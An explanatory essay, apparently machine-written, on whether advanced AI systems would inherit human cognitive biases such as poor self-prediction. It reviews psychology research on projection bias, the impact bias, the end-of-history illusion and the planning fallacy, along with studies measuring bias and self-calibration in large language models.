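# Would advanced AI inherit human cognitive biases, including poor self-prediction?

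## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm of logic, probability or accuracy. Psychologists have described many since the 1970s. In anchoring, for example, people give higher estimates of a quantity after hearing an unrelated high number. In framing, they judge a treatment differently depending on whether a doctor quotes its survival rate or the matching mortality rate. Some biases affect people's judgments about themselves, such as how they will feel after an event, what they will want next month, how well they will resist temptation and how long their own work will take. A self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own future success, effort, behaviour, preferences or feelings.

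Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote, and researchers who give them psychologists' tests often find the same kinds of errors that people make. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of judgment and decision situations. Whether more advanced systems will keep making such errors, and whether they will predict their own behaviour as badly as people do, depends a good deal on where the errors come from.

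### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to inherit human biases runs like this:

1. People make systematic errors of judgment, including errors about their own future.
2. AI systems learn from text that people wrote, people rate the systems' answers, and people design the systems.
3. The text, the ratings and the design pass the errors on.
4. Greater capability does not remove them.

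If all four hold, advanced AI systems will share human biases, poor self-prediction included.

Judging premise 2 requires some knowledge of how developers build these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, a language model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. The result is a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or reward answers whose correctness they can verify, as in mathematics and programming (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Human text influences the model mostly through pretraining, and human ratings mostly through RLHF. Developers' choices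 influence both stages, because they decide which text to keep and what to reward.

Premise 2 is roughly true. It is safe for pretraining but weakens as automatic checks take over more of the later training, because a verifiable reward need not involve anyone's opinion of the individual answer. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data, which algorithms generate, in post-training. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so human writing reaches the student indirectly. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much the leading models rely on each of these methods, because developers publish little about their training data.

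People who hold the inheritance view accept all four premises. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) state a strong version of the view in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They say that LLMs have acquired "the many biases of the species that created them", that training on human preferences may help spread them, and that most of these biases have persisted or grown worse in later models.

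Others hold that AI can be free of human biases, which means rejecting premise 4 and, for some designs, premise 3 as well. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that a digital mind could edit the rules of thumb that mislead it, and that an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place". He wrote before LLMs existed, and anyone who makes the second claim today has to explain why training on human text would not pass those biases on. The first claim has some support. *The Bias is in the Details* reports that greater model size reduced biased answers by up to 39.5 per cent. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work in which GPT-3 made human-like intuitive mistakes that GPT-4 avoided on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting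 wrong answer.

Another objection applies only to premise 3. Perhaps any reasoner with limited time, memory and data has to use shortcuts, and the shortcuts produce the errors. A system that had never encountered human language would then make them too, and text, ratings and design would explain little. Sotala's work also offers some support for this view. He notes that some human biases may come from procedures that make the best possible use of the brain's computing resources, and that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computation causes at least some of these errors. The implications for premise 4 are mixed, because more computation should reduce errors caused by having too little, but no finite system has an unlimited supply.

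### Three meanings of "inherit"

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "inherit". In the plainest sense, a model inherits an error by copying it from data. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that human biases pervade human writing, so a model that learns the statistical patterns of that writing may pick up the reasoning shortcuts along with the grammar. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) goes further and argues that the copying follows from the training objective itself.

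A model can also acquire an error from human ratings or design choices, without any text that displays it. If raters trust answers that sound sure, RLHF will reward sounding sure, and the model may become overconfident even if its pretraining text was cautious. The model's overconfidence would then differ from the human error that led to it, which is trusting confident speakers.

Lastly, people and models may make the same error for a shared reason, such as limited computation. This is inheritance only in a loose sense. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because that shape helps both of them swim, and neither got it from the other.

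The distinction matters in practice because each kind of error needs a different remedy. Cleaner training text would help reduce copied errors but not the others. Errors that come from ratings need different raters or a different reward, and errors that come from limited computation need more computation or better algorithms.

We cannot tell these cases apart just by noting that a model's error resembles a human one. For example, Huang and colleagues gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three models, which picked the first-listed option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 36.8 per cent. They class this habit among biases that arise from training dynamics such as RLHF. That may be right, but the same result would fit two other explanations. People show order effects too (candidates at the top of a ballot gain a few votes), so the models could have copied the habit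 from text. It could also follow from the way a network processes a list.

To identify the source of a model's biases, an experiment has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for the stages of training by swapping the later training data of two models. They concluded that pretraining was the main source of the biases.

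A lack of resemblance to human errors does not rule out inheritance either. A model that has read thousands of programmers' estimates of how long tasks will take might repeat "two days" for a job it finishes in ten minutes. People usually underestimate their own working time, but this model overestimates its own because it copied them. Copying what people say about their futures therefore does not automatically give a model human errors about its own future. The example of anchoring does not reveal this gap in the four-premise argument.

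Some errors look hard to trace to text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention that LLMs prefer text written by LLMs to text written by people, and that models in selection tasks develop biases toward invented social groups about which no prior opinion could exist. They use these cases to argue that cleaner data will not be enough. Although they defend inheritance, the cases also show that copying cannot explain every error.

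### Cognitive bias and social prejudice

Writers on AI use "bias" to mean several things, and Resnik doubts that any unified definition exists. His first attempt at one defines bias as 1/*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between a system's outputs given the input and its outputs when one ignores the input. The less the output depends on the input, the greater the bias, and if the input makes no difference, *D* is zero and the bias is infinite. The formula doesn't refer to a correct answer, so a forecaster who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on every toss of a fair coin would be infinitely biased even though the forecasts are correct.

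Identifying a cognitive bias requires a correct answer, or at least a norm, to compare answers with. Huang and colleagues define cognitive bias in LLMs as systematic, reproducible deviation from correct answers in tasks whose correct answers can be computed. The usual test compares answers to two versions of a question. In one test, Itzhak and colleagues ask what share of a budget to allocate in the control version, and in the treatment version they first ask whether the share should exceed 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers moved in the direction expected from the bias.

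Social prejudice is a different fault from cognitive bias because it can break a moral norm even when the judgment of probability is sound. Resnik observes that a nurse is statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, because most nurses are women. A guest who saw a woman in a dress and a man in a suit, and guessed on that basis that she was the likelier nurse, might be making a sound statistical inference, but would still be doing something unacceptable. Anchoring on an irrelevant number, by contrast, breaks a norm of judgment and wrongs nobody in particular.

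The two kinds of bias overlap. One of the four bias families in *CogBias* consists of ambiguous stories about people of different backgrounds, in which the right answer is "cannot be determined", so the stereotyped answer is also a reasoning error. But evidence about one kind does not always apply to the other. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that biases have worsened in later models, they cite studies of dialect, faces and associations with social groups. The studies they cite on classic reasoning tasks support a narrower claim, that LLMs reproduce human biases and often exaggerate them. The first set of studies therefore gives little support to premise 4 of the argument, as applied to anchoring or overconfidence.

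*Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* (2024) argues that LLMs cannot have cognitive biases because they lack cognitive abilities, and that what people observe is bias in the language of the training data. This definition seems too strict. A thermometer that reads two degrees high has a systematic error, even though it perceives nothing. The objection is more useful as a warning about causes, since giving a human error and a model's error the same name doesn't show that the same mechanism produces both. The paper's explanation is also a version of the inheritance view, in the sense that models copy bias from their data.

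### Forecasts about oneself

Among errors of self-prediction, projection bias has the cleanest definition. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe people who grasp the direction in which their tastes will change and underestimate how far. Write *u*(*c*, *s*) for the value a person gets from consuming *c* in state *s*, where the state might be hunger or addiction. A person now in state *s′* predicts

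*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s′*) = (1 − α) *u*(*c*, *s*) + α *u*(*c*, *s′*).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person predicts their future tastes correctly, and at 1 they expect those tastes to equal their present ones. If a hungry shopper values a pie at 10 now and will value it at 4 tomorrow after lunch, an α of 0.5 means the shopper predicts a value of 7 and probably buys too many pies.

Social projection is the tendency to expect *other people* to resemble oneself. It may be related to projection bias. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, buyers and sellers of coffee mugs each guessed the other side's price too close to their own. The two are still separate errors, since only projection bias is about the self. Social projection has a side role in this subject because people tend to picture non-human minds as human ones. Sotala notes that people do this even when experimenters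 tell them not to. Someone who feels sure that an AI would share our failings may be relying on that tendency more than on the four premises.

What could a "future state" be for an AI system? At least four things qualify, and an observer can check each of them without deciding whether the system feels anything:

- whether it will succeed at a task;
- what the task will cost in time, computation or money;
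- how it will act in a situation that someone describes to it;
- how it would act after further training had changed its dispositions.

The last is the nearest counterpart to a change of taste. Let *u* stand for the rate at which a model refuses some type of request, *s′* for the current model and *s* for the model after retraining. If the model refuses 90 per cent of such requests now, will refuse 30 per cent after retraining, and predicts that it will refuse 75 per cent, its α is 0.75. Impact bias, the human habit of overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings, can't be translated this way without first establishing that the model has feelings to measure.

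### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the events they give an 80 per cent chance happen. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. If someone makes ten forecasts at 80 per cent and five come true, their overconfidence is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points.

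This figure compares averages, so it can hide poor calibration. A forecaster who gave a 0 per cent chance of success to five attempts that succeeded, and 100 per cent to five that failed, would have an overconfidence of zero but terrible calibration.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Pick one success and one failure at random; AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Here are three forecasters, each facing ten tasks of which five succeed:

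| Forecasts | Average forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 80% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| 90% on the five successes, 70% on the five failures | 80% | 30 points | 1.0 |
| 50% on all ten | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |

The forecaster in the middle row is as overconfident as the one above but sorts the tasks perfectly. Anyone who knew this forecaster's pattern could read "90" as yes and "70" as no. The forecaster in the bottom row is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks.

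Real models can also combine the two traits. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked LLMs to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they could not.

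## How well people predict their own future states

Premise 1 of the inheritance argument, that people make systematic errors of judgment, is the best supported of the four. The evidence that people mispredict their own futures is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people predict their tastes, feelings, personality, behavior and how long their work will take. Some of the errors they report are large, but others shrink considerably when researchers compare the forecast with the outcome it was actually about.

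### Tastes

The projection bias formula of Loewenstein and colleagues, in which α is the weight people give to their present taste, predicts two opposite mistakes. Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a shopper who is hungry and 2 to the same shopper when full, and α is 0.4. A hungry shopper who buys for a time when they will be full predicts a value of

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2,

which is more than double the true value. A full shopper buying for a hungry afternoon predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and may turn down a snack that costs 8 and would have been worth 10. General optimism can't explain errors that run in both directions.

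Read and van Leeuwen looked for both mistakes in a 1998 experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. They approached office workers either late in the afternoon, when most were hungry, or right after lunch. Each worker chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be hungry or full. The table shows the share who picked an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

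| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers expected their tastes to change, but not by enough. Far fewer hungry workers wanted the chocolate for a time when they would be full than for a time when they would be hungry. If we take the matching conditions (78 and 26 per cent) as the workers' true preferences and treat the percentages as utilities, α was (42 − 26)/(78 − 26), or about 0.31, for the hungry choosers and (78 − 56)/(78 − 26), or about 0.42, for the full ones. These figures are rough, because a percentage of people is not a utility. Everyone in the experiment had been hungry and full thousands of times, so long experience of a change in taste evidently doesn't teach people how large it is.

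Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge one possible exception to the rule that people correctly predict the direction in which their feelings will change. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to find it more and more irritating.

In this model, projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods when they have many chances to buy. A person's enjoyment of a convertible or a swimming pool varies from day to day, and projection bias makes them overvalue it on good days and undervalue it on bad ones. With a single chance to buy, the two mistakes are equally likely. With many chances, one good day is enough to prompt a purchase, which is usually harder to undo than to make.

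Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested for projection bias using real orders for cold-weather items. If buyers have this bias, someone who orders a coat on a freezing day should overvalue it and be more likely to return it. They estimated that a fall of 30°F (about 17°C) in the temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent, a small effect for a large change in the weather. Car buyers appear to respond more strongly. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which draws on more than forty million vehicle transactions, reports that purchases of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars depend heavily on the weather at the time.

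Sales figures alone can't establish the cause, because a hot day may simply remind people that they need an air conditioner. According to *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, shoppers buy more air conditioners on hot days, search less before buying and choose less efficient models. Theories of memory and attention can explain all three findings. Returns are better evidence, because people who were usefully reminded to buy a coat have no reason to send it back. But they might return a coat they bought in a hurry, so even the catalogue result has another possible explanation.

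### Feelings

In most studies of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and to predict how happy they will feel in general some time afterwards. When that time has passed after the event, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general. In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how winning or losing tenure would affect their happiness, and compared the predictions with reports from former assistant professors who had been through the decision. The predicted effect was larger than the reported one. Wilson and colleagues later found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game.

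Psychologists call this concentration on a single event *focalism*. The football fans made smaller errors after considering what else would occupy them in the days after the match. People also underestimate how quickly they adapt, which Loewenstein and colleagues treat as a form of projection bias. Their best examples come from medicine. Healthy people guessed that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Patients and healthy people may use such scales differently, but the same pattern appeared when researchers followed people waiting for a kidney. Those who received a transplant had predicted a better life than they later reported, and those who didn't had predicted a worse one.

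Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that part of the impact bias came from people misunderstanding the question. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat may take "how will you feel in general?" to mean "how will you feel about the defeat?" If researchers later ask about general happiness without mentioning the election, they are comparing the forecast with a feeling the person never tried to predict.

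Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, the researchers tested this by recruiting 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain. The students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if Obama won. One to three days after he won, half of them reported how happy they were in general, and the other half how happy they were about the result.

The students who reported their general happiness showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters had overestimated their happiness by 0.48 standard deviations, and McCain's supporters had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44. The bias disappeared among students who reported their feelings about the result. McCain's supporters were almost exactly right (0.05), and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted (0.17). The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about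 the election and only 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 overstates the students' self-knowledge a little, because it pools the two camps, and anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have guessed that student's mood fairly well.

Levine and colleagues also asked another 200 students how they had understood the question. Of those who had predicted their happiness "in general", at least 75 per cent said they took it to mean their feelings about the election. In another study, on exam grades, the researchers added two short questions to clarify the meaning. Among students who did worse than they had expected, this cut the overestimate by two thirds, leaving a third that the misunderstanding didn't explain.

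Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies from the wider literature, with 9,870 participants in total, and sorted them by what the researchers had asked afterwards and when. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. They also recalculated two of the figures. The table gives the size of the overestimate in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

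| Question about actual feelings | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that the critics had recoded studies one by one instead of applying a consistent rule. They also noted that only seven studies had asked about the event after a delay, so whether the average differed significantly from zero depended on which ones you kept. This is fair, but it applies equally to their own claim that people are accurate in such cases.

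Part of the dispute was over what counts as "immediately". Levine and colleagues had classed a study as delayed if even a few unrelated questions came between the event and the report. Wilson and Gilbert thought this was absurd, so they ran an experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. They predicted an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who reported their feelings straight away averaged 4.33, those who first answered questions about how well the article was written averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

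Feelings can evidently fade within two minutes, which supports how Levine and colleagues classified the studies. The evidence for accurate prediction is weaker. The difference between 4.92 and 4.33 was in the usual direction, but it was statistically significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. It is less clear whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself, and any such error is probably smaller. Tests of self-prediction, in people or machines, should therefore measure the same thing the subject was asked to forecast.

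### Personality, values and preferences

The end-of-history illusion is the tendency to expect less change in oneself in the future than one reports from the past. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named it in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some participants described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. At every age they could compare, people predicted less change than those a decade older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. This was true of personality, of values such as security and success, and of preferences such as a favourite food or hobby.

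One study asked people how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and they offered $129 on average. Another group, asked how much they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago play next week, offered an average of $80. The study had only 170 participants and the payments were hypothetical, so it provides modest support for the claim that people overpay for future opportunities to indulge their present tastes.

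Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the study for relying on memories instead of data on actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions could still be right. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared their results with a survey of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52 (1 would mean no change). In their own sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. Memory seems accurate on these figures, though the two groups were different people who took different tests.

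Following the same people over time is a better check. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data on 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions roughly nine years apart. On the second occasion, they also predicted their rating in ten years' time. Average satisfaction barely changed (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94), but the average prediction was 8.20. Younger and middle-aged adults' predictions were too high, and older adults' were too low. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

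Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that average satisfaction can stay stable even when individuals' satisfaction rises and falls a lot. When they measured each person's change regardless of direction, people had changed more than they predicted, by about 0.15 points on the 11-point scale.

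The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Harris and Busseri found that 37.7 per cent of people predicted the right amount of change, 26.4 per cent predicted too much and 35.9 per cent predicted too little. Most people were therefore either accurate or expected too much change, but predicting too little was more common than predicting too much.

A deeper problem with measuring change regardless of direction is that even the best possible forecast can count as an underestimate. Imagine a woman who rates her life at 7 and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 6 or 8. Her best single guess is 7, which the researchers record as a prediction of no change. Her rating then changes by one point either way, so they record that she underestimated the change.

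The same problem affects the questions about preferences. If each of five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing, a well-informed person expects two changes but should answer "the same" to every question. Quoidbach and colleagues first collected these answers on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and then reduced them to two categories. The effect was about three times as large after the reduction (a standardised coefficient of 0.19 against 0.06), as one would expect if the two categories had hidden some of people's doubts.

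In one follow-up survey that avoids this difficulty, the researchers asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, without asking in which direction. People still predicted less change than others remembered. This makes the illusion hard to dismiss completely, although the survey again depends on memory.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) measured all three kinds of change in the same people. They followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, testing personality and values in both groups and general knowledge in the second. Students underestimated how much they changed, both when predicting it and when remembering it. If people remember less change than occurred, comparing predictions with memories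 will understate the illusion, contrary to Jarrett's worry.

Random variation may account for some of this, however. A student who feels cheerful on the first test and tired on the second will seem to have changed, even if their personality is the same. Molouki and colleagues found the usual pattern on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which happened to be the steadier of their two personality tests. (People who took it twice within two weeks got scores that correlated at 0.92, against 0.80 for the five-item test.)

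The clearest finding from the year-long study is that students' predictions erred toward improvement. About half the students' personality scores rose and about half fell. On average, the students predicted a rise of nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores rose by only about 0.3. Those whose scores fell had predicted an average rise of 3.62 points and dropped by an average of 12.25. Neither random variation nor cautious guessing would produce such a one-sided error. The students left out the ways in which they might get worse.

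### Conduct

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning tested whether people who think they are more generous than others overrate themselves or underrate others. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of their fellow students would. Of the students asked, 83 per cent said they would buy one, and they expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so, but only 43 per cent did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

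The students were therefore fairly good at predicting other students' behaviour and much worse at predicting their own. They knew their own intentions, but these were a poor guide to what they would do. Epley and Dunning's later experiments suggested that people rely on what others have done when they predict other people's behaviour, but don't apply the same information to themselves.

People can be just as overoptimistic when they predict their own success. In the exam study by Levine and colleagues, 60 per cent of the students expected a grade in the A range, but 18 per cent got one. More than three quarters did worse than they had expected. Many of these students had presumably taken plenty of exams before.

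### Working time

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, despite knowing how long similar tasks took in the past. Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported the best-known demonstration in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses when they expected to submit. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still about a week too short.

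Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while making predictions. The students talked mostly about their plans and seldom about earlier projects. When they remembered missing a deadline, they tended to blame a special circumstance, such as a broken computer, that had no bearing on the next one. Reminding people of their past experience wasn't enough to correct the predictions, but the bias disappeared when they had to work out how that experience applied to the current task. Outside observers didn't make the same mistake, and if anything they overestimated how long other people would take.

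Reference class forecasting turns this observation into a method. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later developed it for planners. The forecaster

1. picks a group of similar past projects;
2. finds out how long they took, or by how much they overran;
3. places the new project within that range, and adjusts only for differences that can be shown to matter.

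Theses in the 1994 study took about 1.64 times as long as predicted, on average (55.5 days versus 33.9). A student in the following year's class who planned on 40 days would do better to tell their supervisor 66. Adjusting an estimate by how long similar projects took has the advantage of not requiring any insight into one's own habits. Choosing which projects count as similar is harder, since a student may feel that their thesis resembles only the ones that went well.

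A more recent study tested how well people judge a tool's effect on their own working speed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

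The planning fallacy doesn't explain this very well, because the programmers misjudged their speed even after they had finished, not only when forecasting it. Economists and machine-learning specialists whom METR asked for predictions were even further off, expecting time savings of nearly 40 per cent, so the error isn't peculiar to self-prediction. Perhaps the programmers felt that they were working less hard and took this to mean that they were working faster.

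METR reported a larger follow-up trial in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR also thought they probably understated the benefit of AI, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The slowdown may well be over. The programmers still misjudged the effect of AI in early 2025, but a measured error of this kind can quickly go out of date when the tools change.

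### Why people get it wrong

Researchers have proposed three main causes for these errors. People may start from their present state and adjust too little, they may neglect relevant past cases, or they may want to think well of themselves.

The workers' hunger when they chose best explains the snack experiment. It shifted their choices for a week later, whether it made the choice look better or worse. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest a related process in their 2013 paper. People find it harder to imagine how they will change than to remember how they have changed, and they may mistake this difficulty for evidence that change is unlikely.

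Neglect of past cases is consistent with the results for the thesis students, who remembered the information they needed. It is also consistent with Epley and Dunning's finding that people predict their own behavior from their intentions, but other people's from what those people do. The snack experiment is harder to explain this way, because people would have to be failing to draw on their experience of thousands of earlier afternoons.

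The wish to think well of oneself would explain people's flattering errors about their generosity, grades and future character. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest it as a cause of the end-of-history illusion too, because people who like their present values have little wish to see them change. But it doesn't easily explain why Harris and Busseri's older adults expected their lives to turn out worse than they did, or why healthy people expected dialysis to be more miserable than patients found it. Culture may also play a part. According to The Psychologist, Haas and Omura report that Japanese and American adults differ in their susceptibility to the end-of-history illusion, so at least some of the error may be learned.

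An AI system could share some of these causes more easily than others. It doesn't need hunger or pride to start a prediction from its present state. A language model predicting how it will act after further training must use its present parameters, and might well adjust too little. But a model often begins a task with no record of its earlier attempts, so it would lack the information that the thesis students had and ignored. Its developers could supply a log of past results, although the model might still give the log too little weight.

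Of the causes of poor self-prediction, the wish to look good is the hardest to apply to AI, because nothing in the human experiments implies that a machine has a self-image to protect. A model could still make equally flattering predictions about itself, either by copying people who had that wish or because human raters rewarded confident answers.

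## The view that AI systems take on human biases from data, ratings and design

On the inheritance view, a language model can pick up human errors by learning to predict what people write, give answers people rate highly, or do well on tests people designed. The mechanism is clearest for text. The evidence on ratings is more mixed, and the newest study of ratings has weakened that evidence.

### How common human-like biases are

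Early tests of LLMs for cognitive biases mostly relied on individual prompts or covered only a few biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases, chosen largely by how often management research mentions them.

Each test compares a model's answers to a control prompt and a treatment prompt. In one case from the anchoring test by Itzhak and colleagues, the model plays a marketing manager setting a budget to promote a new service, and the treatment prompt adds an irrelevant anchor of 87 per cent.

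The researchers used GPT-4o to write 200 management scenarios and to fill in the details of the prompts. They made five versions of the test for each of 30 biases in each scenario, or 30,000 tests in all. They checked 300 of these by hand and found possible flaws in three. The usual score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 40 and 60 per cent give 20/60, or 0.33. A positive score means the model erred in the same direction as people do.

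Each of the 30 biases turned up in at least some of the models. The table shows the average scores for eight of them.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Seek information that can't affect the decision | 0.54 |
| Framing effect | Judge the same facts differently when the wording changes | 0.41 |
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an irrelevant number | 0.39 |
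| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | 0.33 |
| Optimism bias | Overestimate the chance of a good outcome | 0.06 |
| Planning fallacy | Underestimate how long their own task will take | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | Prefer an option because it is the current one | −0.42 |
| Disposition effect | Sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen | −0.69 |

The models barely showed the two biases closest to self-prediction, optimism and the planning fallacy. This is weak evidence that models predict themselves well, because the tests were about a manager's decisions in a story, not the model's own work. The last two rows are evidence against the view that models simply copy people, since the models made the opposite mistake to the one people make.

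Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general capability and the size of its biases. They measured size as the absolute value of the bias scores, so inconsistent answers also count as bias. A program that picked options at random averaged about 0 when signs were kept and 0.54 when they were dropped, well above the language models' average of 0.36. The comparison therefore can't show whether more capable models are less biased.

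The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now about two years old, but later tests have also found human-like errors. *The Bias is in the Details* found them in a test of 45 models, and Huang and colleagues found them in 2026. Human-like biases are common in LLMs, but uneven.

### Text

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Suppose that people answer a certain question in one of two ways, and 70 per cent of the answers in the training text are the biased one. If the model gives the biased answer a probability of *q*, its average loss is

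−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The unit is the nat, which is what information is measured in when the logarithm is natural. Here are the losses for four values of *q*:

| Probability given to the biased answer | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.7, the share of people who gave the biased answer. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that favoured the right answer by 70 to 30 would have a much higher loss than one that gave the biased answer as often as people did.

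*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a related argument to explain why base models are often well calibrated. If a model gave too much probability to all the answers it favoured, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the excess. But this calibrates the model to the text it is trained on. In the example, a probability of 0.7 matches how often people give the biased answer, and would still match if that answer were always wrong. A model can be well calibrated as a predictor of human writing and still inherit the writers' biases.

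The way a developer has the model choose its words can then amplify the error. If the model picks answers at random according to its probabilities, it gives the biased answer 70 per cent of the time, but if it always picks the likeliest answer, it gives the biased one every time. Malberg and colleagues used the second setting, but they let each model reason before it chose, so these percentages don't apply directly to their results. Always picking the likeliest answer may partly explain why researchers sometimes find that LLMs exaggerate human biases. But if only 40 per cent of people make a mistake, a model on this setting never makes it.

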